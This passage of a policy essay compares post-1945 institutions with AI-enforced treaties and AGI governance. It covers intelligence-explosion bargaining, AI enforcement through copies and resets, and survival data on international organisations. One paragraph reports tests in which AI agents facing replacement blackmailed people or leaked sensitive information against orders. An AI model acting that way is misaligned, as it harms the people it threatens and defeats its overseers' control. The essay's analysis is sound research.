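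The same principle would work badly for companies, because a government could gain their votes by taking them over. Suppose seven members have one vote each: the United States, two other states, and four companies, three of them American. If the United States nationalised its three companies, it would have four of the seven votes without any amendment. A treaty could cancel a company's vote when a state nationalises it, but a government can also control a company through contracts and secret orders.

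Giving seats to states avoids most of these problems and keeps the comparison with 1945 fairly close. But a government might promise restraint on behalf of companies it does not fully control, and a state could keep its vote long after its companies had fallen behind.

### Would the leader still need consent?

In 1945 the United States was the strongest country in the world, but it still hoped for Soviet help against Japan and needed allies to lead the post-war world without great expense. Ikenberry's main reason for a victor to accept limits is that its lead will shrink. A state that expected AI to widen its lead would lack that reason.

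In an extreme version that Forethought describes, a project far enough ahead might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing similar AI. Other countries would then have only the power the project chose to give back.

An intelligence explosion could greatly weaken the bargaining position of everyone but the leader. Suppose cooperation between the leader and the others would produce 100 in total, and that without an agreement the leader would get 50 and the others 20. Neither side will accept less than it could get alone, so the others can bargain for between 20 and 50. Now suppose that after an intelligence explosion the leader could get 98% of the cooperative total alone, and the others only 1%. The others could then bargain for at most 2%. If the total had grown a hundredfold, even 2% would make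 them richer than before, but they would have almost no say over anything else.

Forethought says nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. While that uncertainty lasts, a leading country might want an agreement as insurance against losing its lead. It also has reason to offer other countries benefits and reassurance, because they might otherwise attack, steal the AI or cut corners on safety to avoid living under a world government.

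The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that a technological lead does not remove the need for other countries' consent. Even when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. But it had few bombs at first, and a bomb cannot run an economy or replace an army. The comparison with 1945 therefore seems sound for negotiations before an intelligence explosion, but much weaker for those after a large one.

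This is a problem for any promise that a leading state makes before the explosion and has to keep afterwards. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses one such promise, to share AI's benefits.

### Rules that AI systems enforce

AI might itself offer a way to make such promises binding. The post-1945 rules had to rely on governments to carry them out, and governments often reinterpreted or evaded them. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a dominant government or alliance could use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

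1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means to succeed. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police AI system might have to obey the constitution, prevent breaches and consult the AGI about unclear cases.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI to check the working systems, which may change as they learn.

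MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way, but each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems would follow the treaty.

In their paper for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why this might succeed where human institutions have failed. Governments have fallen to invasions and to coups by their own soldiers. They have also changed course when leaders died or when new technologies helped new values to spread. AI systems do not age, and an army of reliably loyal ones would not join a coup. (The authors are unsure how much ageing matters, and mention an estimate that the average dictator would last only four years longer without it.)

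Computers can also preserve a rule almost perfectly. Suppose each stored copy independently has a 1% chance of containing a particular error. If the institution follows the majority of its copies, the chance that it gets the rule wrong falls from 1% with one copy to about 0.03% with three and 0.001% with five. A single disaster could damage several copies at once, so the institution would keep them far apart.

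An AI system could still store a rule perfectly but gradually lose the goal of following it. To prevent this, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest often resetting systems to a state the institution has tested. Copies that have learned less could supervise those that have learned more. For a hard decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they agree. If it also had uncontested military and economic power, it could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and watch for threats. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storing information and resisting challengers solid, but are less certain that AI systems would keep the right goals.

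Enforcement this strict would have caused serious trouble after 1945. An AI system that applied Article 27 of the Charter literally would have blocked every substantive resolution on which a permanent member abstained. One that enforced the IMF's original Articles would have kept requiring fixed exchange rates after they had collapsed. Asking what the founders meant would not always have helped, because the American and Soviet governments disagreed in San Francisco about whether a veto could stop the Council from discussing a dispute.

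But flexibility has mostly favoured strong states. The nuclear-weapon states have put off disarmament talks for decades, and the Assembly declined to take away the Soviet Union's vote over its unpaid dues. Weaker states might prefer an enforcer that made no exceptions. Such an enforcer could still allow some change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic voting. In principle, AI systems could enforce an expiry date and stop a leading state from prolonging interim terms.

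*Treaty-Following AI* makes the more modest proposal that each state design its own AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. This builds on law-following AI, the subject of O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Treaty-following agents could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, and they would be less likely to break the treaty in ways their government could deny having ordered. The article cites research in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. However, a state could give the forbidden job to its soldiers or to undisclosed AI agents.

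Reliable alignment, meaning that AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, is the hardest condition to meet. The same article reports tests in which leading AI agents facing replacement blackmailed people or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct orders not to do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that enforcement would need only about human-level AI, and that a dominant institution could take its time because it could ban faster but less reliable systems. This reply is much more persuasive for a world government than for two rivals, since each rival would fear falling behind if it used slower AI.

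Two rivals would also have to verify each other's systems, including secret ones. MacAskill thinks future methods of reading an AI system's goals could make this possible "in principle at least". Even then, a third country or a company might build a stronger system and overturn the arrangement.

Some objections apply even if the technology works. To avoid changing its views, an institution might ban whole areas of philosophy or stop technological progress. Repeatedly resetting and testing AI systems could be seriously wrong if those systems have moral status. The founders might also write bad rules that nobody can later correct.

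Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal its founders could not later change. The behaviour of the Security Council's five permanent members supports this doubt. They value the veto because it lets them decide each case separately, and a government that likes this freedom may not want to hand enforcement to an AI. It might be more willing to let the AI enforce the veto itself. MacAskill suggests that some values of the American founders could last for an extremely long time if the United States built them into AI-enforced institutions. By the same reasoning, a veto copied from the Charter into an AI-enforced treaty could easily outlast the UN.

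### How unusual is the UN?

The UN and the IMF still exist, and anyone who studies only surviving institutions will probably overestimate how long institutions last. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, all with at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 (39%) no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had lasted less than twenty.

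An organisation's end does not always mean that cooperation failed. Successors replaced 61 of the 218 that ended, as the UN replaced the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with other bodies or joined them. That leaves at most 117, or 21% of all those founded, that ended with nothing directly replacing them. Only four of the 218 ended because their founding treaty expired.

European regional organisations were about seven times as likely to end as worldwide ones. Technical organisations lasted well, including what are now the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874. Security organisations survived less well than average. Organisations with many members tended to survive, though this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. The risk of ending also fell once an organisation had lasted about thirty years.

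By these standards the UN was always likely to survive, since it is open to nearly every state and does many kinds of work. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence for the value of the veto than it first appears. Forethought's AGI project has nine founders and bears directly on security, so it looks more like the organisations that ended early.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that external shocks were a leading reason international organisations ended. About 25% of existing organisations ended during the 1930s, and 29% during the 1940s. A large intelligence explosion would presumably be at least as big a shock as the ones in those decades.

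*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk that an international organisation will die rises with the share of members that leave. But organisations often survive the departure of a region's dominant state, and many of those states come back, often after reforms. An AGI project might not survive the departure of the United States, which might take the companies and most of the computers with it.

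These figures count organisations, not the rules inside them, so they miss cases like the IMF's fixed exchange rates, which collapsed while the Fund carried on. The three parts of the post-1945 settlement are also not independent tests, because many of the same governments wrote all three within 24 years. A random sample of founding rules, taken from both dead and surviving organisations, would be a better guide to how long an AI institution's founding rules might last.
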